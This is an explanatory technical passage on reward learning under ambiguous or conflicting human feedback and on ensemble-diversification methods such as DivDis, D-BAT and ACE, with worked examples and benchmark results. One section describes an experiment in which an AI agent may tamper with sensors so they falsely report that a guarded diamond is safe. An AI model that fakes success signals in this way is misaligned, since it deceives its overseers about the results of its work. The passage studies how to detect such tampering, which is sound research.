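Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. A developer can build in similar ones. Assuming that people usually act in their own interest, for instance, rules out the explanation that the coffee drinker always acts against it. A stronger assumption can rule out much more. Skalse and colleagues' table shows that if people make mistakes in a known pattern, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, their behaviour fits far fewer reward functions than perfectly rational behaviour would.

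These gains depend on the assumption being true. Skalse and colleagues note that people are rarely either perfectly rational or noisy in the way the models assume. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) examines comparisons from several experts whose reliability is unknown, some of whom may systematically give the wrong answer. Even with limits on how much weight an expert can have, R and −R both remain possible, because reversing the reward and every expert's reliability together leaves the predicted comparisons the same. Knowing that one expert is honest would settle which is correct, but that knowledge has to come from outside the comparisons.

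What a rater's answers imply about the reward also depends on how we assume the rater judges. A rater may judge a clip by the reward the robot collects or by how well the robot chooses its actions. The trip to the pharmacy collects no reward under R, but it is the best available move. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the reward is easier to identify under the assumption that raters judge the robot's choices. That is a reason to prefer this assumption only if raters do judge that way.

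Attention causes a further difficulty, as Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows. Suppose 55% of raters choose one chatbot answer over another. The Bradley-Terry model takes this to mean that the answers are almost equally good. But one may contain a serious error that few raters notice. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing an answer is

η + β × Δ

where Δ is the difference in quality after careful thought, β is the attention paid to it, and η covers habits such as choosing whichever answer comes first. With η at zero, a 55% share requires β × Δ to be about 0.2. The quality difference could be 0.2 with full attention (β = 1), or 2 with a tenth of it. More votes of the same kind would not separate these cases.

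Uneven attention from raters can even cause a worse answer to be ranked first. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but raters spot C's faults easily only when they see it next to B. A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but B wins 60% of its comparisons on average and A only 55%, so a Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first.

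The votes can reveal this failure. If a single score per answer explained them, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A would add up to zero, but here they add up to about 1.1. Xing applied this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, and found departures from zero too large to be sampling noise, so no single score per model fits those votes. Passing the test would be weaker evidence, because votes can pass it even when a consistent liking for a familiar format distorts the ranking.

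More data doesn't always make up for a faulty model of the situation either. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider systems that must estimate something they can't observe, such as a user's goal. More comparisons shrink one part of their bound on the error in the learned reward, but not the part due to errors in those estimates.

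### Raters who want different things

So far we have assumed that all raters want the same thing. Now suppose that 60% of them value option A at 1 and option B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the option they value more, A wins with 60% of the votes, but its average value is 0.6, compared with 0.94 for B. B's average is higher because the majority only slightly prefers A, while the minority gets no value from A.

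A second population would vote in exactly the same way.

| | 60% of raters | 40% of raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | A 1, B 0.9 | A 0, B 1 | A 0.6, B 0.94 |
| Second population | A 1, B 0 | A 0.9, B 1 | A 0.96, B 0.4 |

B has the higher average in one population and A in the other, so no method could get both right from the votes alone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in general in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the data, including the rater's identity, instructions and mood. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so feedback teaches the chatbot to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who need it.

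They also proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their average win rate when every pair of options is equally likely to come up. Voting theorists call this rule the *Borda count*. It gives the same order as average value if hidden context spreads each option's value around its average in the same way, but not in general.

The average is not obviously the right target, because it requires a common scale for different people's values and, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn, could favour a group with extreme preferences. But under the Borda count, the ranking of two answers can depend on how often a third appears in the training data, which is hard to defend. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers and two equally large groups of raters. Raising the third answer's share of the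 training data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each option a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version of this *distributional preference learning*, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and the probability that a beats b is

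F((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values. An option that some raters love and others hate should get a wide spread, and more data will not shrink it, because it represents disagreement and not a lack of evidence.

They tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others the less harmful. The models received no label showing which instruction applied to each comparison. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in value came from the responses themselves rather than hidden context. With the mean-and-spread version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. With the version that used a fixed list of values, it also dropped,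 from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. When the fixed-list version scored responses by the low end of their range, it favoured harmful answers to manipulative prompts in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model.

So the method can detect that raters meant different things, but it does not necessarily recover the average. If A and B are the only options and A gets 60% of the votes, the formula can match the votes only if A has the higher mean, which is wrong for the first population. This is partly because the method treats the values of A and B as independent, even though each rater has a view of both. Given the true spread of values for each option in that population, it would predict that A wins only 48% of the time.

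Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify another gap, which is that all the probabilities stay the same if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same number, or if a constant is added to every mean. They address this by asking whether each response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If a response clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. If it clears the low bar 98% of the time and the high bar still 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 0.5.

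In the first population, an acceptance threshold of 0.5 would reveal the problem, since everyone would accept B and only 60% would accept A. On four real datasets, Fang and colleagues' method produced better reward models than the alternatives they tried. But the extra labels came from other reward models and from scores by people or language models, so any misreading in those sources would carry over.

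Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, look for signs of how strongly people feel by asking the same person the same question several times. In the first population, A's supporters should waver, because they like B almost as much, while B's supporters should not. With the better methods in the paper, the number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the gap in average value narrows. It roughly doubles when the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, while the simplest method needs about 100 times as many. Existing data seldom contain such repeats, and an early Chatbot Arena dataset had fewer than three votes per user. The result also assumes that everyone wavers to the same known degree when two options are equally far apart in value to them.

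Response times could help when raters are anonymous. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model in which people decide faster when they care more. It shows that choices and response times together can recover the average preference if each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Xing's distinction suggests a limit, since a slow answer might mean either that two options are close or that the difference is hard to see.

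Even an accurate distribution for each response can show that people disagree about response 1 and about response 2 without showing whether the people who like one also like the other, so it does not provide a set of complete candidate readings. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that keeps whole reward functions. One version considers every set of weights, for instance on hospital cases and lockdown strictness, that fits all the answers so far, and uses disagreements among them to pick the next question. This version requires the answers to be consistent with each other. If one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, no set of weights fits both answers, and the candidate set is empty unless the developer first separates the raters.

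## How are the candidate readings found?

When a reward function is a weighted sum of a few known features, software can keep every set of weights that fits the answers so far. This is impossible for an image classifier with millions of weights, because countless settings fit the labels and most of the differences between them are trivial. Lee and colleagues make the search manageable by counting two classifiers as different only if they give different labels to at least one image in the unlabelled target data.

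Suppose the source photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, and there are four target images, one for each combination of animal and ground. The source labels determine the labels for the two familiar combinations. Each of the other two could be labelled "cow" or "camel", which leaves four possible rules.

| Target image | Animal rule | Background rule | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
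|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | camel | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | camel | camel |

The "both" rule labels an image "cow" only if it shows a cow on grass, while the "either" rule does so if it shows a cow or grass. Hardly anyone would want these mixtures, so a useful search should find the animal rule and the background rule instead.

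Training several ordinary networks rarely produces different readings. If one feature is much easier to learn than the others, simplicity bias leads every network to rely on it. If the features are about equally easy, the networks tend to blend them in the same way. In a test by Lee and colleagues with inputs of three numbers, independently trained networks all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three. The problem also appears at a larger scale. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues trained five classifiers on ImageNet from different seeds. The classifiers gave an average of 1.05 distinct labels per validation image, where 1 means all five agree and 5 means no two agree.

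### DivDis: heads with unrelated answers

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, after its two stages, diversify and disambiguate. It uses one network with several *heads*. A head is a final layer with its own weights, which turns the features from the shared earlier layers into a label. The diversifying stage minimises

source loss + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × balance term

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the developer sets. The source loss is the usual one, added up over the heads, so every head has to fit the source labels.

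The *mutual information* of two heads measures how much the label from one reveals about the label from the other. Let p(a, b) be the share of target images that head 1 labels a and head 2 labels b, and let p₁(a) and p₂(b) be the shares for each head separately. The mutual information is the sum, over all pairs of labels, of

p(a, b) × log( p(a, b) / (p₁(a) × p₂(b)) )

Suppose head 1 has learned the animal rule and head 2 the background rule. Each of the four pairs of labels then occurs once in the four target images, so p(a, b) is always 1/4. Each head predicts "cow" half the time, so p₁(a) × p₂(b) is also 1/4. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the mutual information is 0.

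If both heads have learned the background rule, they both predict "cow" for half the images and "camel" for the other half. Each of these two matching predictions contributes 1/2 × log(1/2 ÷ 1/4), for a total of log 2, or about 0.69. Minimising the loss therefore discourages the heads from learning the same rule. The mixed rules, "both" and "either", have a mutual information of about 0.08, which is also higher than that of the animal and background rules.

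Two heads that always gave opposite labels would also score log 2, since either label determines the other. Lee and colleagues chose the measure partly because a head that reverses another head's answers disagrees with it everywhere but still relies on the same feature.

The heads can also reach zero trivially if one of them labels every target image "cow", because its label then reveals nothing about the other's. A flexible network might do this and still fit the source labels if it can tell source photographs from target ones. The balance term discourages this by comparing the share of target images that a head gives each label with an expected share, such as the share in the source data. If the developer expects half the images to be cows, a head that always outputs "cow" incurs a penalty of log 2.

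Each training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, because the network processes both a batch of source images and a batch of target images. In a simple two-dimensional test, both heads first learned similar rules that fitted the source data, and their rules diverged only later.

### D-BAT: one model after another

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) consider how wrong a model that has learned the source labels could be on target data whose labels are unknown. If some model that fits the source data is also right on the target data, the first model's error can't exceed its disagreement on the target data with the most different model that fits the source data. Their method, D-BAT ("diversity by disagreement training"), looks for that most different model.

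1. Train one model on the source labels in the ordinary way.
2. Train another on the same labels, with a penalty for every target image on which it agrees with the first.
3. For a larger set, repeat step 2 with penalties for agreeing with any earlier model.

With two labels, the penalty for an image is α times

−log( p₁(cow) × p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) × p₂(cow) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the labels would differ if each model drew one at random from its own probabilities. If both models are 90% sure that an image shows a cow, that chance is 0.18 and the logarithm gives 1.7. If one is 90% sure of a cow and the other 90% sure of a camel, the chance is 0.82 and the result is only 0.2.

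Suppose the first model follows the background rule. The animal rule differs from it on two of the four target images, while each mixture differs on only one, so the animal rule receives the smallest penalty. Pagliardini and colleagues proved a version of this result for two features, such as colour and shape, that both match the label throughout the source data. If the first model uses only colour, and the target data contain every combination missing from the source data, the second model will use only shape.

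The result depends on the first model learning a clean rule. If it had learned the "both" rule, the most different rule that fits the source labels would be the "either" rule, and D-BAT would return two mixtures. Training both models at once might avoid this dependence, but Pagliardini and colleagues found joint training unstable.

The penalty also applies to ordinary cows on grass, for which the animal and background rules give the same answer. If α is too large, the second model may learn wrong answers only because they differ from the first model's. The experiments used values of α from 1 down to one millionth, with smaller values for large networks and for target data that resembled the source data.

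Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of difference. If the target data contained only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal and background rules would always give opposite labels, and DivDis would score them as badly as two identical heads. Their own penalty would give this pair the best possible score, but it would penalise the same pair on target data where the two rules often agree, so neither measure suits every target dataset.

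A more technical doubt applies to all such penalties. A small change in a network's weights usually doesn't affect whether two labels differ, so training has to use a smooth substitute for disagreement. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, examined two substitutes closely related to D-BAT's. They proved that a model can minimise either one yet disagree less on the target data than it could while still fitting the source data. They did not prove this for D-BAT's own penalty, but they noted that it lacks a formal guarantee. The substitute they proposed did better than the existing ones in almost 80% of their tests.

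### ACE: disagreement on selected images

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) push the heads to disagree only on the target images where they already differ most. The developer sets a lower bound on the *mix rate*, the share of target images on which the candidate readings disagree. In the four-image example, the mix rate for the animal and background rules is one half.

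Suppose two heads have both learned something close to the background rule, but head 1 gives the animal slightly more weight.

| Target image | Head 1: chance of cow | Head 2: chance of cow | Head 1 cow, head 2 camel | Head 1 camel, head 2 cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Cow on sand | 40% | 30% | **28%** | 18% |
| Camel on grass | 60% | 70% | 18% | **28%** |
| Camel on sand | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

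The last two columns multiply the heads' probabilities. For cow on sand, for instance, 0.4 × 0.7 is 0.28. ACE then proceeds as follows.

1. Divide the bound equally between the two directions of disagreement. With a bound of one half and four images, that is one image for each direction.
2. For each direction, select the images with the highest probability. Here they are the cow on sand and the camel on grass.
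3. Treat the selected disagreement as if it were the correct answer. For the cow on sand, the loss is −log(0.4) − log(0.7), or about 1.27. It falls as head 1 moves towards "cow" and head 2 towards "camel".
4. Select again for every new batch, and raise the bound gradually from zero to its full value as training goes on.

Head 1 learns the animal rule and head 2 learns the background rule. The loss on the target images can then fall to zero, because ACE doesn't push the heads to disagree on the cow on grass or the camel on sand. D-BAT's penalty could never reach zero for this pair of rules. When one direction of disagreement is much more common in the data, Daniels and colleagues use a variant that selects the most likely disagreements overall, instead of an equal number in each direction.

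ACE turns a small initial difference into a large one, so some difference has to exist already. It also relies on the concepts people care about forming well-separated clusters, because training heads to be confident tends to move the border between their labels into regions with few images. Daniels and colleagues think such clusters are likely but do not prove that they exist.

### How well the searches worked

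The most common test is Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbird and landbird pictures pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, 240 show a bird on a mismatched background. Lee and colleagues removed those 240 so that bird type and background matched in every training image. Their target data were unlabelled images with all four combinations of bird and background, and they then used 16 target labels to choose between two heads.

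The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model classifies least accurately. DivDis reached 82.4%, against 34.8% for an ensemble of two independently trained networks. The same selection step raised the ensemble's score only to 36.0%, so the gain came from the search rather than the extra labels. Without the balance term, DivDis reached 77.5%.

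Lee and colleagues ran similar tests on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. In their version of MultiNLI, every contradictory pair contained a word such as "never" or "nobody".

| Task with complete correlation | Ordinary training, worst group | DivDis, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird or background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| CelebA: open mouth or lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
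| CelebA: attractiveness or smile | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI: contradiction or negative word | 22.8% | 71.5% |

On the ordinary version of CelebA, where hair colour is the label and gender the misleading feature, DivDis scored 55.0%. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong, reached 81.1%, but its developers needed labels for each person's group to choose the settings. When they chose the settings by average accuracy alone, it fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%. DivDis suits source data that several rules fit, and ordinary CelebA contains some exceptions to the misleading rule. These exceptions can't fully explain the low score, because ordinary Waterbirds also contains exceptions and DivDis reached 85.6% there.

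Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on ordinary Waterbirds in 2025. They trained two heads using only the bird labels and measured whether one had learned the bird and the other the background. The bound for ACE was either 0.1 or 0.5.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
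| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The worst-group scores of ACE 0.5 and DivDis are too close to separate, since DivDis varied by about 8 points between runs. ACE scores clearly higher on the background, which matters for a candidate set because it means the other head learned a recognisable second reading. Daniels and colleagues used test labels to decide which head to score as the bird head, so the table measures the quality of the set, not how well anyone can choose from it.

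D-BAT's poor result may be largely due to the settings. Pagliardini and colleagues had reported 88.7% average accuracy on Waterbirds with an α of 0.0001, whereas Daniels and colleagues used 0.15. The order of training also seems to matter. When Daniels and colleagues gave the first model background labels, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, which fits the idea that D-BAT needs a clean rule to disagree with.

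On six other tasks, all with complete correlation, ACE did better than both older methods when its assumed bound on the mix rate was correct and fairly close to the true rate.

The two groups also disagree about how to choose settings such as λ₁ without target labels. Lee and colleagues found that the settings that worked best on held-out source data also tended to work well on the target data. But they tested this on ordinary Waterbirds and CelebA, whose source data contain exceptions to the correlation. Without such exceptions, two heads that both use the background fit the source data perfectly. On tasks of this kind, Daniels and colleagues found no relation between DivDis's source loss and its target accuracy. For ACE, they found that the combined loss on held-out source and target images, which requires no target labels, was a very good guide to target accuracy.

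*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds with complete correlation without using a candidate set. Its method uses *background-invariant* features, which stay the same when the scenery behind an object changes. This is the better result if the developer already knows that the background is irrelevant, but the method removes one of the readings in advance, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know which feature matters.

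### Harder and more realistic tests

Results are weaker when the second feature is hard to learn. On the images that pair a digit with a car or truck, ordinary networks ignore the photograph. DivDis raised accuracy on the photographs from chance to just over 75%, and D-BAT reached 73.3% in a similar test. D-BAT's accuracy fell to 58.0% when its target images contained frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks.

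Lee and colleagues tested whether DivDis could find more than two readings by using collages of four small pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the label. For each picture, they measured how well the best head had learned it.

| Method | Digits | House numbers | Clothes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
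| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

Chance is 50%. Four heads for four readings found the easiest reading almost perfectly but barely found the hardest. A developer could not tell from the number of heads that the set failed to cover all four readings.

Camelyon17 is a more realistic test. It consists of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours at a hospital absent from the training data. With unlabelled images from the validation hospital, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy and D-BAT 88.8%, so the two methods are roughly level. The best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images reached 86.7%. D-BAT reached 93.1% when its unlabelled images came from the test hospital itself, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training. Nobody built a second reading into Camelyon17, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the models had learned distinct, meaningful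 rules.

One set of chest X-rays contains a known false clue. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. Doctors need the software for patients who have not yet had treatment. Lee and colleagues measured the chance that the classifier scores a random patient with a collapsed lung but no drain higher than a random patient without a collapsed lung. DivDis raised that chance only from 71.7% to 73.7%.

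### Searching without target data

All three methods need unlabelled images on which the readings give different labels, and a developer may have none. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues instead compare how classifiers use their inputs. For each classifier they compute a *gradient*, a list of how much its top score would change if each input feature changed slightly. They then penalise the dot product of two classifiers' gradients, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. If one classifier responds only to the animal and another only to the ground, the dot product of their gradients is zero.

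The method can fail because two networks can have unrelated gradients and still use the same information. For example, one network could use a cow's legs and the other its head, which are different parts of the image but belong to the same animal. Pagliardini and colleagues tried the method with two classifiers and found that it barely improved use of the harder feature unless overall accuracy fell. It works better with many networks. On the collages, 16 networks reached 58.4% on the photographs, more than DivDis with four heads. Teney and colleagues used as many as 96 networks. But when Lee and colleagues doubled the height and width of the collages, their version of the method found only the digits.

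Rubinstein and colleagues look for disagreement within the training data. Their method gives each training image a weight equal to its loss divided by the square of the average loss in its batch. An image with a loss of 4 in a batch that averages 2 gets a weight of 1. Later in training, when both losses have fallen to a quarter of those values, its weight is 4. The weights are low early in training because a high loss may only mean that the models have not learned much yet. The method then applies D-BAT's penalty to a randomly chosen pair of models, mostly on the high-loss images.

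They tested it on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are difficult for standard classifiers. Averaging the predictions of five models gave 43.0% accuracy, compared with 37.8% for D-BAT's penalty on separate images, 36.3% for DivDis and 37.9% for a single model. With 50 models, the new method's accuracy rose to 50.6%.

The method makes ensembles more accurate, but it's doubtful that it finds readings. In the version that was best at detecting corrupted images, the five models gave five different labels even to ordinary validation images. At most one of the five can be right, so the models have not learned alternative rules that fit the data. The cow problem shows why this can happen. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, a hard example may be a blurred cow or a cow partly hidden by a fence. Disagreement about that image doesn't separate a rule based on the animal from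 one based on the grass.

The same concern applies to a method from *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), which blurs a random 30% of the training images. Every head must label the clear images correctly, and a penalty encourages the heads to disagree on the blurred ones. Blurring does not separate features that appear together, such as a cow and the grass it stands on. But the method is meant to detect unfamiliar satellite and aerial images, and for that the heads only need to disagree.

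*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) describes another approach, in which each classifier represents a class by a typical point in a network's feature space. Each classifier trains on a different random subset of the data and is penalised for choosing points similar to the others'. Adding this penalty gave better worst-group accuracy on four datasets than random subsets alone. Random subsets, like any resampled data, help only if the full dataset contains some exceptions to the usual pattern.

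### Language models

Two recent methods look for several readings in language models. The first, HyRe, comes from *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), which added 100 heads to a reward model with two billion parameters, increasing its size by only 0.03%. All the heads learn from the same human preferences, and no penalty is used to make them differ. They differ because each head's output includes a random function that training can't change. The trainable part of each head learns to compensate for this function on the training data, but the random functions still make the heads' outputs differ elsewhere. HyRe later gives more weight to heads that agree with a few labelled examples from a particular user or task.

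The heads differ in useful ways. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the original model scored 88.4% and a plain average of the heads scored 87.1%. The best weighting of the heads scored 93.1%, but the researchers used the test answers to find it.

But some readings were largely missing. On comparisons in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers, the average of the heads was right 50.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Reweighting raised this to 57.7%, while a model trained on such comparisons reached 73.3%. Reweighting also gave no improvement on four datasets where the material had changed, such as wildlife photographs from new cameras, rather than people's preferences. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that the heads may be unable to express the right rule. HyRe avoids the need for target data but depends on random variation to produce the intended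 reading.

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a problem closer to supervising AI systems. For example, an AI agent is supposed to protect a diamond, and several sensors report whether it is safe. In the trusted examples, the sensors are always right. In the others, the agent may have tampered with them so that they report that the diamond is safe when it isn't. A language model that learns only from the trusted examples could learn either "the diamond is safe" or "all the sensors report that the diamond is safe", because both fit every label.

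The agent in these examples never tampers when the diamond is safe, so the two readings can disagree in only one direction. ACE therefore needs only one kind of disagreement, in which one head predicts that the sensors report success and the other predicts that the diamond is gone. The head that predicts "gone" in these cases must be the one about the diamond, so the researchers could pick the intended reading without labelling any target examples.

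The experiments used small models, with 350 million and about one billion parameters, on the diamond task and a similar task with short stories. Each method's score was the chance that it would rank a real success above a faked one. ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on the diamond task, and it clearly beat DivDis and the simple baselines on the stories. The best method on both tasks was a detector trained to recognise examples in which the sensors contradict each other. It scored 98.5% on the diamond task and 96.1% on the stories, but it can learn only from an agent that sometimes tampers with one sensor and misses another. ACE does not use the sensor readings from the untrusted examples, so it could still work against an agent that never leaves such a contradiction.

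## When do these methods miss the intended reading?

A search can return two clearly different readings and still leave out the intended one, which cannot be chosen later. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied when this happens to DivDis and D-BAT. They assumed a perfect final choice by scoring only the candidate that did best on the test labels, so a low score means no candidate came close to the intended reading.

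### The effect of the target data

DivDis and D-BAT suit different target data, as the comparison of their penalties suggested. When the data contains only cows on sand and camels on grass (a mix rate of 1), D-BAT favours the right pair of rules and DivDis penalises it. When all four combinations of animal and background are equally common (a mix rate of 0.5), DivDis favours the right pair and D-BAT penalises it.

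Benoit and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which every input is a point in a square. In the cow example, cows are on the right and camels on the left, with grass at the bottom and sand at the top. The source data fill the bottom right quarter (cows on grass) and the top left quarter (camels on sand). A candidate is any straight line through the centre, with "cow" on one side and "camel" on the other, so the animal rule is a vertical line and the background rule a horizontal one. The first model has already learned the background rule, and each method trains a second model. DivDis normally trains its heads together, but here it trains them one at a time to make the comparison fair.

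| Mix rate | Second model from D-BAT | Second model from DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Animal rule | A diagonal line halfway between the two rules |
| 0.5 | Background rule with its labels swapped | Animal rule |

D-BAT trains for disagreement on every target point. At a mix rate of 1, the animal rule disagrees with the background rule on all of them and also fits the source labels. At 0.5, half of the target points are ordinary cows on grass and camels on sand, where the two rules agree. Only the reversed background rule disagrees on every point, and it gets every source label wrong.

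DivDis looks for labels that are unrelated to the first model's, which here means agreeing with it on half of the target points. The animal rule does so when the mix rate is 0.5. When it is 1, the animal rule never agrees with the background rule, so DivDis settles on the diagonal, which calls half of the desert cows camels. For a mix rate m between 0.5 and 1, the angle between its line and the animal rule has a tangent of

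(2m − 1) / m

At a mix rate of 0.75 the line is already 34 degrees off, and at 1 it is 45 degrees off.

The proof overstates D-BAT's failure because it assumes that both models are completely certain of their labels. Agreeing on even one target point then carries an infinite penalty, so D-BAT switches to the reversed rule as soon as the mix rate drops below 1. When Benoit and colleagues trained real classifiers on this task, D-BAT's line turned gradually.

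The same pattern appeared in the images that pair a digit with a car or truck. D-BAT was most accurate on the vehicles at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other mix rates. Tuning the penalty strength separately for each mix rate did not remove the pattern. Both methods fell to chance as the mix rate approached zero. No choice of penalty could prevent this, because the target images then contain nothing on which the two readings differ.

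The effect was much smaller on photographs of faces. Benoit and colleagues used a version of CelebA in which all blond people in the source data are women and all dark-haired people are men. The intended reading was hair colour.

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, one model at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method still does best where the theory predicts, but only by one or two points. These are average accuracies, which could hide larger changes in a small group such as blond men. The 30-point drop is therefore a possible result rather than a typical one.

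Daniels and colleagues ran a broader test on six image and text tasks with complete correlation, at five mix rates from 0.1 to 1.0. They measured how well the two heads learned both readings, compared with ordinary training. DivDis again did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, and both got worse further from those values. ACE with an assumed bound of 0.1 beat the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1 but lost accuracy as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above, and poorly below that. ACE is Daniels and colleagues' own method, but their results for DivDis and D-BAT agree with those of Benoit's group.

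The best mix rate for DivDis is not always 0.5, because it depends on how common each label is. In one of the CelebA tests by Daniels and colleagues, 92% of the people in the target data had dark hair and 80% were women. If hair colour and gender were unrelated, the two readings would disagree on

0.92 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.20

or about 75% of the portraits. The actual mix rate in that test was also 0.75, so the right pair had a mutual information of about zero. Uneven groups like these may be one reason why DivDis lost so little at high mix rates in the CelebA tests of Benoit and colleagues.

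### Can a developer estimate the mix rate?

ACE requires only a lower bound on the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues proved that if the bound is no higher than the true rate, the right pair of readings has the lowest possible loss, but other pairs may have the same loss. Suppose the readings disagree on half of the target images and the developer sets the bound at 0.1. Two heads that disagree on only a fifth of the contested images can reach that lowest loss, and ACE then gives them no incentive to disagree on the rest. This would explain why the version with a low bound did worse at high mix rates. A bound that is too high instead forces the heads to disagree on ordinary cows on grass.

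Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the mix rate by training ACE with many different bounds and comparing the loss on held-out images. Suppose the true mix rate is 0.3. Runs with bounds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 should all reach a similar loss, since there are enough contested images to satisfy each bound. At 0.4, ACE has to create disagreement where the readings agree, so the loss should rise. The developer picks the highest bound before the loss rises.

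The loss predicted the mix rate very well on artificial images and moderately well on Waterbirds and CelebA. It is hard to decide how large a rise in the loss should count. Daniels and colleagues admit that they chose their threshold ad hoc, knowing the true mix rates and the test results, and that nobody has checked whether it works for other datasets. A developer with a new problem would not know the true mix rates or the test results.

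The developer also has to choose between ACE's two versions, depending on whether both directions of disagreement are about equally common. Using the wrong version made a large difference to the results. In the CelebA data, nearly all the disagreements are dark-haired women and very few are blond men. A developer who already knows this has a fairly good idea of the two readings that the search was supposed to discover.

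Even with the right bound, the heads may disagree about something irrelevant. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can use any unrelated feature as long as they remain accurate on the source data. Suppose all the source photographs were taken during the day and some target photographs at night. Two heads could both label daytime photographs by the ground but give opposite labels to night-time ones. They would fit every source label and often disagree confidently, but neither would have learned to recognise a cow. Daniels and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, adding a penalty for representing source and target images differently.

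### Many different candidates can all be wrong

Benoit and colleagues proved that a set of candidates can be large and varied and still not include a good one. Suppose there are four target photographs, two of cows on sand and two of camels on grass. The source labels do not cover these combinations, and a large network can fit any labels, so all 16 ways of labelling the four photographs are possible. Here are seven of them.

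| Candidate | Cow on sand 1 | Cow on sand 2 | Camel on grass 1 | Camel on grass 2 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cow | cow | cow | cow | 2 |
| B | camel | camel | camel | camel | 2 |
| C | cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 |
| D | camel | cow | camel | cow | 2 |
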